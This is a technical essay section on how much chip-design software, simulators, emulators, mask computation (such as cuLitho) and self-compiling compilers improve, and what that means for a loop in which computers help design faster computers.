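For a harder test, called LEKU, Cong and Minkovich kept the function of the 70-table circuit but destroyed its structure. They rewrote each output as one long formula of the inputs, then broke the formulas into simple gates. The largest version had over a million gates. A perfect program would reduce it to 70 tables or fewer. The four programs produced circuits of about 5,000 to 35,000 tables, which is 72 to 504 times the size of the 70-table circuit.

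The programs were good at covering a given network with tables but could not recover a good network once its structure had been obscured. Cong and Minkovich warned that poor results on artificial circuits do not imply poor results on real ones, and said they did not know how often real designs contain anything similar. Fiser and Schmidt later tested this and found that synthesis programs also did badly on other circuits whose structure had been completely obscured, but that such descriptions do not occur in practice. For example, an engineer who needs a multiplier does not write out a formula for every output bit.

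Smaller tests on ordinary circuits have still found waste. Ling, Singh and Brown, in *FPGA technology mapping* (2005), took circuits that the best available programs had already mapped. They repeatedly picked a small piece and used a SAT solver to find the fewest lookup tables that could replace it. This reduced the total area of some circuits by up to 67 percent. Cong and Minkovich were less optimistic and took the results as a sign that mapping programs would be hard to improve, but they noted that the method only looked at pieces with up to ten inputs and would miss larger rearrangements.

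Placement and synthesis therefore have different kinds of room for improvement. If a placement program produces wires 20 percent longer than the best possible, a perfect one would shorten them by a sixth, and that gain is available only once. It equals about a quarter of one of the doublings used to measure returns to research. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for synthesis. The 500-fold gap does not show how much could be saved on real chips, because it measures how much the programs depend on the structure that engineers give them. That dependence affects the improvement loop, because if people supply the overall arrangement of the logic, faster computers will mostly help to refine it. A program that could find better arrangements by itself might gain far more than one that maps the existing arrangement perfectly.

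### What graphics processors sped up

Analytic placement mostly repeats the same calculation for millions of gates, which suits graphics processors. Lin, Dhar and colleagues (2019) noticed in *DREAMPlace* that it also resembles training a neural network, because both adjust millions of numbers step by step to reduce a total penalty. They wrote their placement program with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit. Running on a graphics processor, it completed global placement about 40 times faster than RePlAce did on an ordinary multi-core processor, with equally good layouts.

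Some of the researchers worked at Nvidia, which makes graphics processors. The improvement loop is unusually direct here, because the company's chips speed up the software used to design chips. In *DREAMPlace 2.0*, Lin and colleagues extended the work to the other stages of placement. Detailed placement was hard to speed up because moving one gate changes the wires of every gate it connects to. One of their solutions is to pick out gates that share no nets, so the processor can move many of them at once.

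These are the times for the largest test circuit, with about 2.2 million gates. The older software ran on up to 40 processor threads.

| Stage | Older software (seconds) | DREAMPlace 2.0 on a graphics processor (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Global placement | 2,171 | 21 |
| Legalisation | 50 | 8 |
| Detailed placement | 274 | 15 |
| Reading and writing files | 60 | 48 |
| Whole run, including overhead | 2,555 | 122 |

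Global placement became about 100 times faster, but the whole run became only 21 times faster. Reading and writing files used to take about 2 percent of the run time and now takes almost 40 percent. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If global placement took no time at all, the run would still last 101 seconds, which is about 25 times faster than the original. Later programs for graphics processors have roughly halved the time for global placement, which would save about 10 of the 122 seconds on this circuit.

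The layouts were no better, with total wire length on this circuit differing by less than a tenth of a percent between the two programs. The speed-up covered only placement that aims for short wires, and Lin and colleagues left signal timing and room for routing to future work. The run fell from 43 minutes to two, so an engineer who repeated it a hundred times during a two-year project would save less than three days of waiting. Commercial runs include many more steps and can take far longer, but the larger benefit of faster placement is probably that engineers can try more floorplans and choose the best.

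### Where the gains went

Companies mostly used better EDA software to design larger chips rather than to design the same chips more quickly. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), a forecast that the chip industry produced jointly, estimated that designing the hardware of a typical chip for a portable consumer device cost $25.7 million in 2011. It estimated that the same design would have cost about $7.7 billion without the improvements in design technology made between 1993 and 2009.

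The estimate comes from a model of design productivity, measured in transistors designed per engineer per month. The model assigns a productivity gain to each major improvement in tools or methods, so leaving out an improvement raises the number of engineer-months needed. As Kahng, Lee and Li report in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016), the model's 2013 edition put the total design cost, including software, at $45.4 million, compared with $1 billion without the improvements made after 2000. If improvement had stopped in 2013, the modeled cost would have reached $3.4 billion by 2028.

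There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Design & Reuse, a website for chip designers, reported criticism that a widely used ITRS slide on design costs was based on a single design from one company. No company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable device, either. Without the improvements, companies would have made simpler chips or reused old designs. The figure is better evidence of how much extra work the tools made possible than of how much money they saved.

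Taken at face value, the 2011 estimate implies that design productivity rose 300-fold over the 16 years of improvements, doubling about every two years. The number of transistors on a chip was growing at roughly the same pace, and the productivity gain only kept the cost of a design under control as designs grew. This fits Jed's recollection that design cycles at Intel did not get much shorter.

By some measures, design tools fell behind manufacturing. ITRS had warned for years of a productivity gap because the number of available transistors was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them. Kahng and colleagues report that each new generation of manufacturing technology after 2007 allowed twice as many transistors in the same area, but leading processors achieved only 1.6 times as many. After three generations at that rate, a processor has about half the density that manufacturing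 allows. *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* (Kahng, 2018) reports that high design costs were keeping some designers from using the newest technologies at all.

Kahng and colleagues also ran four versions of a leading commercial layout program, released between 2010 and 2015, on the same three small designs. Compared with the 2015 version, the oldest produced wires 13 percent longer and chips that used 9 percent more power, and it took 31 percent longer to run. One of the versions in between took 90 percent longer than the 2015 version, so running time did not fall steadily. When the researchers tried one design with a newer manufacturing process, the two oldest versions left more than 5,000 violations of the factory's rules. Part of the five years' programming had therefore gone into handling new rules, work that did not improve existing designs. The tests were small, and the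 researchers did not present them as a full measure of progress.

Working habits help explain why the running time falls so little. Kahng writes that customers want an answer overnight, and that EDA researchers have trouble publishing a method that shortens wires by 1 percent if it takes three times as long. Programmers therefore leave out some of the work so that the program finishes overnight. When computers get faster, they can restore some of it, and engineers still get their layout the next morning, but the layout is slightly better or is for a larger circuit.

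Choosing a better layout over an earlier finish can also make commercial sense. ITRS gave a rough rule that a week of design time is worth about 1 percent of performance, because competing chips improve at about that rate. By this rule, a company gains as much from making its chip 5 percent faster as from finishing it five weeks earlier. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a programme to cut the design time of certain complex chips from about 130 weeks to 30 without losing performance. By the same rule, that cut would be worth nearly a threefold gain in speed.

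Faster placement and routing alone could not achieve such a reduction, because engineers also have to verify that the design works. In 2011 the ITRS described verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions".

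## Simulation, verification and mask computation

Engineers find many of a chip's faults by simulating the design long before the chip is made. Simulation is slow because the simulator has to calculate, largely one step at a time, what millions of gates will do at once.

### How a logic simulator works

The simulator takes the same text description as logic synthesis. The description defines registers, which are small groups of storage bits, and the logic between them. At each clock tick, every register takes a new value that the logic has computed from the old values. The simulator represents the design as a graph in which each node is a register or a piece of logic and each edge is a connection.

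An event-driven simulator keeps a queue of signal changes. Suppose one input of an AND gate is 1 and the other changes from 0 to 1. The simulator recomputes the gate's output, finds that it has also changed to 1, and adds an event to the queue for every gate that this output feeds. If the output had stayed the same, the simulator would have added no events. When the queue is empty, the simulator moves on to the next moment of simulated time.

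This saves a lot of calculation, because most of a chip is idle at any moment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GSIM*, simulated XiangShan, a large open-source processor, and found that only about 4.6 percent of its nodes were active in each cycle. But managing the queue also takes time, often more than it saves. Full-cycle simulators such as Verilator, a widely used free program, have no queue. They evaluate every node in a fixed order each cycle and are generally faster.

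Chen and colleagues measured how fast Verilator, running on a single thread of a desktop computer, simulated four processor designs as each booted Linux. The last column of the table shows how long Verilator would take, at that speed, to simulate one second of a chip running at 3 GHz.

| Simulated processor | Nodes | Simulated cycles per second | Time for one second at 3 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student project | 9,933 | 900,000 | 56 minutes |
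| Rocket | 234,807 | 30,000 | 28 hours |
| BOOM | 571,038 | 9,000 | 4 days |
| XiangShan | 6,218,427 | 900 | 39 days |

The desktop processor took about four million of its own clock ticks to simulate one tick of XiangShan, and it spent much of that time waiting for instructions. Verilator writes a separate run of instructions for each node, and Tang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *ARMOR* that these can add up to thousands of kilobytes for every simulated tick. The processor's fastest instruction memory held 32 kilobytes. In their tests, more than 70 percent of the processor's capacity to start new operations went unused because the instructions had not arrived. Such memory works best when a program soon repeats the same instructions, but a simulator uses most of its instructions once per simulated tick, so millions of the processor's own ticks can pass before it needs them again (*Parendi*,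 2024).

Simulation does not speed up in proportion to the number of processor cores, because neighbouring parts of a circuit have to exchange a few bytes at every tick. The figures from Chen and colleagues imply that eight threads made Verilator only about three times as fast on XiangShan. Emami, Pourghannad and colleagues (2023) reported in *Manticore* that the best simulators often ran fastest on a single core.

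This weakens the improvement loop, because single-core speed now improves much more slowly than it once did. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the improvement at more than 50 percent a year from about 1986 to 2003, but less than 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2017. Chips kept growing, and a design with twice as many nodes takes at least about twice as long to simulate. A new computer can therefore take longer to simulate the chips of its own generation than an old computer took to simulate the chips of its time.

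Programmers have made up some of the difference. GSIM, a simulator by Chen and colleagues, groups nodes that tend to change together and skips a whole group when nothing in it needs updating. With this and other changes, it started Linux on XiangShan 7.3 times faster than Verilator, which would cut the 39 days to about five. Tang and colleagues noticed that most nodes use fewer than 16 bits of a 64-bit processor word, so their program packs several similar nodes into one word and computes them together. It ran 1.6 times faster than the best earlier simulators on processor designs and 2.7 times faster on AI chips.

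No simulator could run fast enough to test everything. A program that checked a billion pairs of numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try every input of a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. Storage makes the problem worse, because a chip with n bits of storage can be in up to 2ⁿ states. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so its number of possible states has 2,467 digits. Doubling the simulator's speed would let an exhaustive test cover only one more bit in the same time. Engineers instead generate random inputs within set rules, record which parts of the design the tests have exercised, and run real software on the simulated chip.

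### Emulators and the chips inside them

Running real software takes billions of cycles, so companies use emulators, which evaluate many gates at once in hardware. *The Great Divide* (Rizzatti, 2026) describes three ways of building them. IBM developed large arrays of simple processors that compute only Boolean logic, and Cadence, one of the main EDA companies, still uses this approach in its Palladium emulators. Other manufacturers use FPGAs, either designed specially for emulation or bought from general suppliers. An FPGA can run faster because its circuits are configured to match the structure of the new design, but software first has to place and route the design on it.

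*Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (Ganpati, Tamura and Young, 2026) includes results from Skymizer, a Taiwanese company that used the Palladium emulator to check a processor for language models. The figures come from the vendor and its customer. Preparing the design took about ten minutes for Palladium and 12 hours for an FPGA. The engineers then tested the unbuilt processor by running a language model with about a billion parameters until it produced two tokens, or pieces of text, which took 5.2 days in a simulator and 20 minutes on the emulator. With a much smaller model, the time fell only from 13.5 minutes to three. The emulator ran the model itself about 45 times faster, but setting up and closing the job took most of the three minutes.

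Emulators are the most direct example of the improvement loop. Synopsys (2026), another large EDA company, announced new emulation systems built around AMD's FPGAs and quoted an AMD engineer who called such machines critical to checking AMD's processors. AMD thus uses its existing chips to imitate its next ones. Similarly, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company's Blackwell AI processor would not exist without Palladium, as Design & Reuse reported. The Palladium model that Cadence introduced that year contains Nvidia networking chips.

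Huang's remark does not imply that an emulator twice as fast would bring the next processor much sooner. Over the decades, manufacturers have increased the capacity of emulators far more than their speed. Rizzatti writes that the first emulator from the EDA company Mentor Graphics, in 1996, held fewer than 100,000 gates. The 2024 Palladium can hold 48 billion. Rizzatti also writes that large emulators of the type Mentor sold in the late 1990s often ran below 1 MHz. Skymizer's engineers put the speed of emulation at about 1 MHz in 2026.

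The amount of testing companies want has also grown. Siemens (2026), which also sells these machines, announced that Nvidia had run tens of trillions of cycles in a few days on an FPGA-based prototype. A finished chip at 2 GHz runs ten trillion cycles in 83 minutes. Synopsys expects the industry to need quadrillions of cycles, and a single emulator at 1 MHz would take almost 32 years to run one quadrillion.

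### Proving that two circuits agree

Formal checking covers all inputs at once by having a SAT solver search for an input on which two circuits differ. Engineers feed both circuits the same inputs and connect each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. The solver then checks whether any of these gates can output 1. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) uses the usual name for this combined circuit, a miter.

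The solver needs the formula as a list of clauses, each a set of conditions of which at least one must hold. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output p becomes three clauses:

(not p or a), (not p or b), (p or not a or not b)

The first two force both inputs to be 1 whenever the output is 1, and the third forces the output to be 1 whenever both inputs are. The formula grows in proportion to the number of gates, although the number of possible input combinations doubles with each additional input.

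The solver then alternates between guessing and working out what follows. Take the circuits f = (a and b) or (a and c) and g = a and (b or c), which logic synthesis treats as interchangeable. The miter requires f and g to differ, and a solver could rule this out as follows:

1. It guesses that f is 1, so g has to be 0.
2. It guesses that a is 1. Since g is 0, b and c must both be 0, but that makes f 0, which is a contradiction.
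3. It traces the contradiction back to its causes and adds a new clause, that f and a cannot both be 1. Then it withdraws the second guess.
4. Since f is still 1, the new clause makes a 0. But f is then 0, another contradiction. The only guess left is the first, so the solver records that f must be 0.
5. Now g has to be 1, so a is 1. With a at 1 and f at 0, b and c must both be 0, but that makes g 0. No guesses remain to withdraw, so the formula has no solution and the circuits are equivalent.

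Three inputs have only eight combinations, and a simulator would have tried them just as quickly. The benefit comes in large formulas, where a short learned clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations the solver has never tried. Lecture slides by Ganesh (2011) describe the other main parts of a modern solver. After a contradiction, the solver can go back past several guesses at once. It also restarts the search from time to time and deletes some learned clauses. It spends most of its running time working out the forced consequences of each guess.

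Circuit checkers also exploit the similarity between the two circuits, which are often versions of the same design. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes a method called sweeping. A program first simulates both circuits on some inputs to find pairs of internal points that always seem to have the same value. Starting near the inputs, a solver then tries to prove that each pair is equal, and the program merges the pairs that pass. By the time the program reaches the outputs, much less of the circuit may be left to compare. The method gains less when the two circuits share little internal structure.

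*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the problem's theoretical difficulty with its practical use. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Solvers nevertheless handle many large formulas from industry, and decades of better algorithms have widened the range they can handle. But a solver proves only what engineers ask it to prove, so if the original description of a circuit contains a mistake, an equivalence check will pass a new circuit that contains the same mistake.

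### Fewer chips work the first time

Verification takes roughly half of project time, and most projects run late, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chips and FPGAs. A tool that removed all of this work could therefore at most double the pace of design. It would also save some manufacturing time, because faults that escape verification can force a company to correct the layout, make new masks and wait for new wafers.

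Such repeats have become more common. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reported that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips had achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024, already the lowest in more than 20 years of surveys. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that before then, designs had grown and verification had improved at similar rates, and the success rate had stayed fairly stable.

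The size of the fall is uncertain. The 2026 survey by Siemens, which sells verification tools, had 320 participants from custom chip projects, so 5 percent is about 16 people. Designers of processors and AI chips were especially well represented, and Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Foster warned against attributing the decline to a single cause. He noted that companies now have to check how hardware, software, power management and security work together, and parts that pass their tests separately can still fail in combination.

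AI tools had not reversed the trend by then, although many engineers were using them. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of faults and write tests, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated into their verification work.

### Why a mask does not look like the chip

After tape-out, the largest computing job is to calculate the masks. A lens makes an image of a mask by collecting the light that passes through or reflects off it. Fine patterns spread this light over wide angles, and some of it misses the lens, so the finest detail never reaches the wafer. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern, is

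half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nanometres, less than a fifth of the wavelength. The newest factories use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres at an NA of 0.33. The image degrades well before it reaches the limit. Corners become round, the ends of lines pull back, and close neighbours can merge.

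Optical proximity correction (OPC) changes the mask to compensate. The program cuts the edges of every shape into short segments, then predicts what the current mask will print. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the brightness I at each point of the wafer as a weighted sum:

I = Σ wₖ |M ⊗ Φₖ|²

M describes the light leaving the mask, each Φₖ is a blurring pattern that depends on the lens and the light source, and wₖ is its weight. The symbol ⊗ means applying the blur across the whole mask. Another formula estimates where edges will form in the light-sensitive coating.

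The program measures how far each printed edge is from its intended position and moves the mask segment to compensate. If an edge falls 2 nanometres short, and each nanometre of mask movement (measured at wafer scale) moves the printed edge by 1.6 nanometres, the program proposes a move of 1.25 nanometres. But this move also changes the light falling on neighbouring shapes, and the new mask shape may break a rule about what the mask maker can produce. The program therefore checks the rules, accepts the permitted moves, and predicts the image again. In one set of runs, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used 16 rounds of this process.

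Inverse lithography starts from the desired image and searches for a mask that would produce it. Because the program can do more than shift the edges of the original shapes, it often produces smooth curves that look little like the circuit. These masks print better, but computing them typically takes about ten times as much computation as OPC. Graphics processors had cut the time from weeks to days for older manufacturing processes, but this was still too slow for widespread use with extreme ultraviolet light.

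### cuLitho as a test of the loop

In 2023, Nvidia introduced cuLitho, a software library that runs these calculations on its graphics processors. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, was among the first to adopt it, so Nvidia's processors help make the masks for their successors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho* reports that Nvidia claimed a 40-fold speed-up at the launch, which would cut the work for a mask from several weeks to eight hours.

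NVIDIA (2024) then announced that TSMC was moving the library into production. In joint tests, the companies had measured speed-ups of 45 times for curved masks and nearly 60 times for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges. NVIDIA estimated that a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million hours of processor time. On 100,000 ordinary processors, that work would take almost two weeks.

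Such gains required Nvidia to rewrite nearly the whole program. Predicting the image suits graphics processors, but it often takes only half the running time of OPC, so making it infinitely fast would just double the overall speed. To make the whole job 50 times faster, programmers must speed up the code that takes at least 98 percent of the running time. Much of the work besides image prediction is geometry, such as finding edges that are too close together, which is harder to divide among thousands of small processing units.

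Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and the Belgian research centre IMEC, tested the result on 25 of IMEC's layouts. On average, cuLitho ran OPC 34 times faster than ordinary processors. Adding an AI model that proposes a good starting mask halved the number of rounds and raised the speed-up to 57 times. The team then used some of the saved time to correct each mask for slight focusing errors as well as for perfect focus, which they thought would take too much computation on ordinary processors. Compared with ordinary processors correcting for perfect focus alone, cuLitho was still 14 times faster with this additional correction, or 24 times faster with AI.

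The extra hour and a half produced masks that tolerate larger focusing errors. On test wafers, the range of focus that gave acceptable patterns grew from 59 to 80 nanometres, and the average error in line width fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. The researchers compared these masks with ones that had no focus correction, so the improvement came from the correction, which the faster calculation had made practical. Factories may get more working chips from each wafer, but the study used test layouts from IMEC and did not measure production at TSMC.

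The savings in money were smaller than those in time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimated that the 57-fold speed-up would cut the cost of computing each chip layer by a factor of 5.7, because graphics systems cost much more than ordinary servers. NVIDIA (2026) reported a still more modest-sounding gain from TSMC's use of cuLitho in production, a 20 to 50 percent improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time for the same cost of ownership. This figure does not measure a program's running time, so it does not contradict the earlier ones. It is probably closer to the overall benefit to a factory, which has to pay for the machines and complete other steps too.

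The proportion of time saved is even smaller for the loop as a whole. If computing the masks takes three weeks of a two-year project, cutting that to eight hours shortens the project by about 3 percent. The company saves those weeks again whenever a fault forces it to replace a full set of masks, but the new wafers still take months to manufacture.

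## Compilers that compile themselves

GCC and Clang, the two main free compilers for C and C++, are written largely in C++, so each can compile its own source code and run the result. A compiler can therefore benefit from its own output within the hour, whereas chip design software can't run on the chips it helped to design until a factory has made them.

### Three builds and a fixed point

A processor cannot run source code directly, so building a new version of a compiler takes an older compiler that already runs. As GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains, the standard procedure builds GCC three times:

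1. The compiler already on the machine translates the new source code. The result, stage 1, follows the new version's rules, but its own machine code came from the old compiler.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code. The result, stage 2, follows the new rules and also benefits from them.
3. Stage 2 translates the source code once more, which gives stage 3.

Suppose the new version adds a rule that makes every program run 20 percent faster. If stage 1 needs 60 minutes to translate the source code, stage 2 needs 50. Both stages apply the same rules, so they produce identical output. Stage 3 is therefore the same program as stage 2, byte for byte, and also needs 50 minutes. Mathematicians would call stage 2 a fixed point, because using it to translate the source code produces stage 2 again.

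GCC's developers use the fixed point to find faults. The build can compare stages 2 and 3, and a difference means something has gone wrong. Runaway growth would need an extra gain in the third round, but such a gain would count as a bug here.

The gains would shrink more gradually in a compiler that searched for improvements until a time limit ran out, because a faster copy could search further. Suppose that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, and that the original compiler's search produces a copy 20 percent faster. That copy searches 20 percent more in the same time, so it produces one 24 percent faster than the original. The next is 24.8 percent faster. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the total never passes 25 percent. This estimate is generous, since a search usually finds the biggest improvements first.

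### What a profile adds

Where a program can go two ways, the source code doesn't show which way is more common, so an ordinary compiler has to estimate it. Profile-guided optimisation replaces the estimate with a measurement. The compiler first builds a version of the program that counts how often each part runs. A programmer runs this version on typical work, and the compiler uses the counts to build the final version.

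Compilers normally translate each source file separately. With link-time optimisation, they leave some decisions until all the files are together, so they can merge code from one file into another.

Developers of LLVM, the toolkit that includes Clang, applied both methods to Clang 7, with the compilation of Clang itself as the typical work. They then added BOLT, a tool that uses further measurements to rearrange a finished program. LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives the times on a 48-core machine:

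| Version of Clang 7 | Seconds to compile Clang |
|---|---|
| Ordinary build | 253 |
| With profile-guided and link-time optimisation | 203 |
| With BOLT as well | 180 |

The last version runs 1.4 times as fast as the first. BOLT's share of the gain came almost entirely from putting frequently used code close together. The processor executed nearly the same number of instructions as before, but the number it did not find in its fastest memory fell from 22 per thousand to 15.

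BOLT cut the time for compiling Clang by 11 percent, but the time for compiling MySQL, a database program, by only 7 percent. Compiling MySQL uses different options, which run parts of Clang that the measurements had missed. When the developers added measurements from compiling MySQL, the saving for MySQL rose to 8 percent.

*Performance Regression in LLVM* reports that profiles made Clang 6 to 15 percent faster in tests of seven versions from Clang 8 to Clang 20, depending on the version and how the testers collected the profile. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* reports a 22 percent speedup for the Windows version.

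Profiles get past the fixed point because they add new information about how the compiler runs. Repeating the procedure should help very little, because the faster Clang would run the same functions on the same source code, and a second profile would look much like the first.

People have obtained far larger gains by redesigning part of a compiler, which a compiler cannot do by repeatedly compiling itself. *TPDE-LLVM* describes a new back end, the part that produces machine code, that runs 10 to 20 times faster than LLVM's own back end does with optimisation switched off. The resulting programs run about as fast but are 10 to 30 percent larger. The new back end supports only a typical subset of LLVM's input and two processor families.

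### Fitting values into registers

Optimisation means rewriting a program to do less work while giving the same output. If the source code contains 60 × 60 × 24, the compiler can work out 86,400 in advance so that the processor doesn't have to multiply the numbers when the program runs. If a loop repeats a calculation whose result never changes, the compiler can move the calculation in front of the loop.

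One of the most valuable steps is deciding which values to keep in registers, the processor's few fastest storage places. Other values have to wait in memory, which is slower. Take this short program:

1. a = the input
2. b = a + 1
3. c = a × 2
4. d = b + c
5. print a × d

The program needs each value from the line that computes it to the line that last uses it. Two values needed at the same time cannot share a register. Here `a` overlaps with `b`, `c` and `d`, and `b` overlaps with `c`. But `d` can take over the register of `b` or `c`, because the program doesn't need either after line 4.

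In 1981 Gregory Chaitin and colleagues at IBM published a way of treating the assignment of values to registers as a map-colouring problem. Each value is a point, each register is a colour, and a line joins any two values that are needed at the same time. The compiler has to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour.

With three registers, Chaitin's method begins by removing any point that has fewer than three neighbours, since one colour will always be left for it. It can remove d, which has one neighbour, then b, which now has two, and then a and c. It then puts the points back in reverse order and gives each a colour that none of its neighbours has. The result could be c in register 1, a in register 2, b in register 3 and d in register 1.

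With two registers, the method can remove d but then gets stuck, because a, b and c all overlap. The compiler has to "spill" one of them, or keep it in memory for a while. It could copy a to memory before line 3, put c in a's register, and load a again for line 5.

Colouring a graph with as few colours as possible is NP-hard, so compilers rely on heuristics for large functions. Register allocation also depends on other optimisations. Copying a small function into the place that calls it saves a jump and may reveal more constants, but it can put more values in use at once and cause spills to memory. As in placement and routing software, a better method for one step can therefore make the final result worse.

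### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed, as a counterpart to Moore's law, that compiler advances double computing power every 18 years. He assumed that about 36 years of research on optimisation had made typical programs about four times faster, which is two doublings, or one every 18 years.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested the claim with a standard set of benchmark programs on a workstation from the late 1990s. He compared their speed with the compiler's optimisations switched off to the best results the manufacturer had reported for a nearly identical machine. On average, optimisation made eight programs that mostly use whole numbers 3.3 times faster (range 2.4 to 5.0). It made nine scientific programs, which mostly use floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals), 8.1 times faster on average (range 3.5 to 17.3).

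Scott counted compiler research from 1955, so these factors represent 45 years of work, or just under 3 percent a year for the first group and just under 5 percent for the second. He estimated that hardware improved by 60 percent a year.

One of the eight whole-number programs was a version of GCC. Optimisation made it 2.8 times faster, which is a rough measure of how much the whole field of compiler optimisation could speed up a compiler.

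Even with optimisation off, the compiler in the experiment used some techniques that the first compilers lacked, so the experiment may understate the gain. It may also overstate it, because the manufacturer could choose the best settings for each program, which ordinary users rarely do. For the scientific programs, Scott also used a different compiler for the slow versions, so part of the factor of 8.1 may be a difference between compilers. Most importantly, the experiment does not show when each improvement arrived. IBM's first Fortran compiler already optimised its output in the 1950s, and much of the gain may be nearly as old.

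Compilers also do more than make programs run faster. Scott reports another researcher Bill Pugh's view that optimisation matters most where it lets programmers use convenient language features without slowing their programs down. If this helps someone finish a design tool in one year instead of three, the compiler has saved them two years of work that no benchmark measures.

Later measurements suggest that the pace has not picked up. In *On Proebsting's Law*, a graphics programmer writing as zeux (2022) compiled a library for processing 3D shapes with versions of LLVM from 2010 and 2020. The newer version mostly made the library 10 to 20 percent faster, and zeux suggested changing the law's doubling time from 18 years to 50. The library had already been carefully tuned by hand, which may have left unusually little for a compiler to improve. The newer version also took more than twice as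 long to compile the library with full optimisation, because it did more work on each program.

The tests of Clang 8 to Clang 20 also included eight programs from a newer benchmark set. At a common optimisation setting, these programs ran about 11 percent faster on average when compiled with Clang 20 than with Clang 8, after roughly six years of development. A video encoder gained 47 percent, and without it the average gain falls to 7 percent. At the highest setting, one program ran fastest when compiled with Clang 8.

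A single program also dominates the results in ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers*, which compared LLVM 20 with LLVM 22 in 2026. Average gains ranged from 1.5 to 7.9 percent, depending on the processor and the type of program. A program that calculates with encrypted data became 63 to 129 percent faster, and the testers could not tell which change was responsible. *Why AI may not foom*, which cites Scott's figures in the debate about self-improving AI, suggests an explanation. A compiler must handle a huge variety of programs, so a large speedup in one barely changes the average.

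SPEC's 2026 benchmark set includes LLVM's optimiser (*723.llvm_r*). Chip companies use such benchmarks to show how fast their processors are, so they have a reason to design processors that run compilers well.

### Matrix multiplication, 53,000 times faster

Programmers can speed up a program far more by restructuring it than its compiler can. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) give the best-known example in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, where they argued that software would have to supply more of the growth in computing performance as transistors stopped shrinking. Their example program multiplies two square tables of numbers with 4,096 rows each, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

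Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, lecture slides for an MIT course, works through a version of the example on a machine with 18 processor cores:

| Change | Time (seconds) | Speed-up from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program in Python | 21,042 | |
| Same program in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| Same program in C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 |
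| All 18 cores in use | 3.0 | 18 |
| Tables divided into small blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Compiler allowed to use vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions written by hand, and other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8 |

Vector instructions process several numbers at once. In all, the program became about 53,000 times faster. Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the original article's figure as 62,806.

The two steps that came from the compiler's settings made the program about six times faster. Moving from Python to C contributed a factor of 18, and programmers' other changes contributed a factor of about 480.

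Reordering the loops helps because the processor fetches 64 bytes from memory at a time, enough for eight adjacent numbers. The original program read one of the tables down its columns, so it used one number from each fetch and threw away the other seven. In the new order, it does the same arithmetic but reads along the rows and uses all eight. Dividing the tables into blocks serves a similar purpose, since the program can finish with a block while it is still in fast memory.

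The total is larger than the gain most programmers could expect. Few people who cared about speed would start with the Python version, and Intel's ready-made library already did the job in 0.41 seconds. The final program ran at 42 percent of the machine's theoretical maximum, so further tuning on that machine could make it at most 2.4 times faster. Chen calls matrix multiplication an exception.

Smaller inefficiencies are common, however, and they multiply. In IEEE Spectrum's *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law*, Leiserson and two colleagues describe programmers who adapt existing code to a new purpose instead of writing more suitable code. If each layer of adapted code runs at 80 percent of the possible speed, a program with 20 layers runs at about 1 percent. Gwern, an independent writer, has collected cases in which careful redesign made software at least ten times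 faster. But somebody has to study each program to find its waste, and a company may not know how much it will gain until it has paid for the work. Leiserson and colleagues expected the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

### Why the compiler leaves these gains behind

A compiler may change a program only if the output stays the same for every possible input. A programmer can often see that a change is safe even when the compiler cannot prove it. Suppose a function reads numbers from one table and writes results to another. If the two tables could overlap in memory, reordering the work might overwrite numbers the function has not yet read. The programmer knows the tables never overlap, but that fact may appear nowhere in the code.

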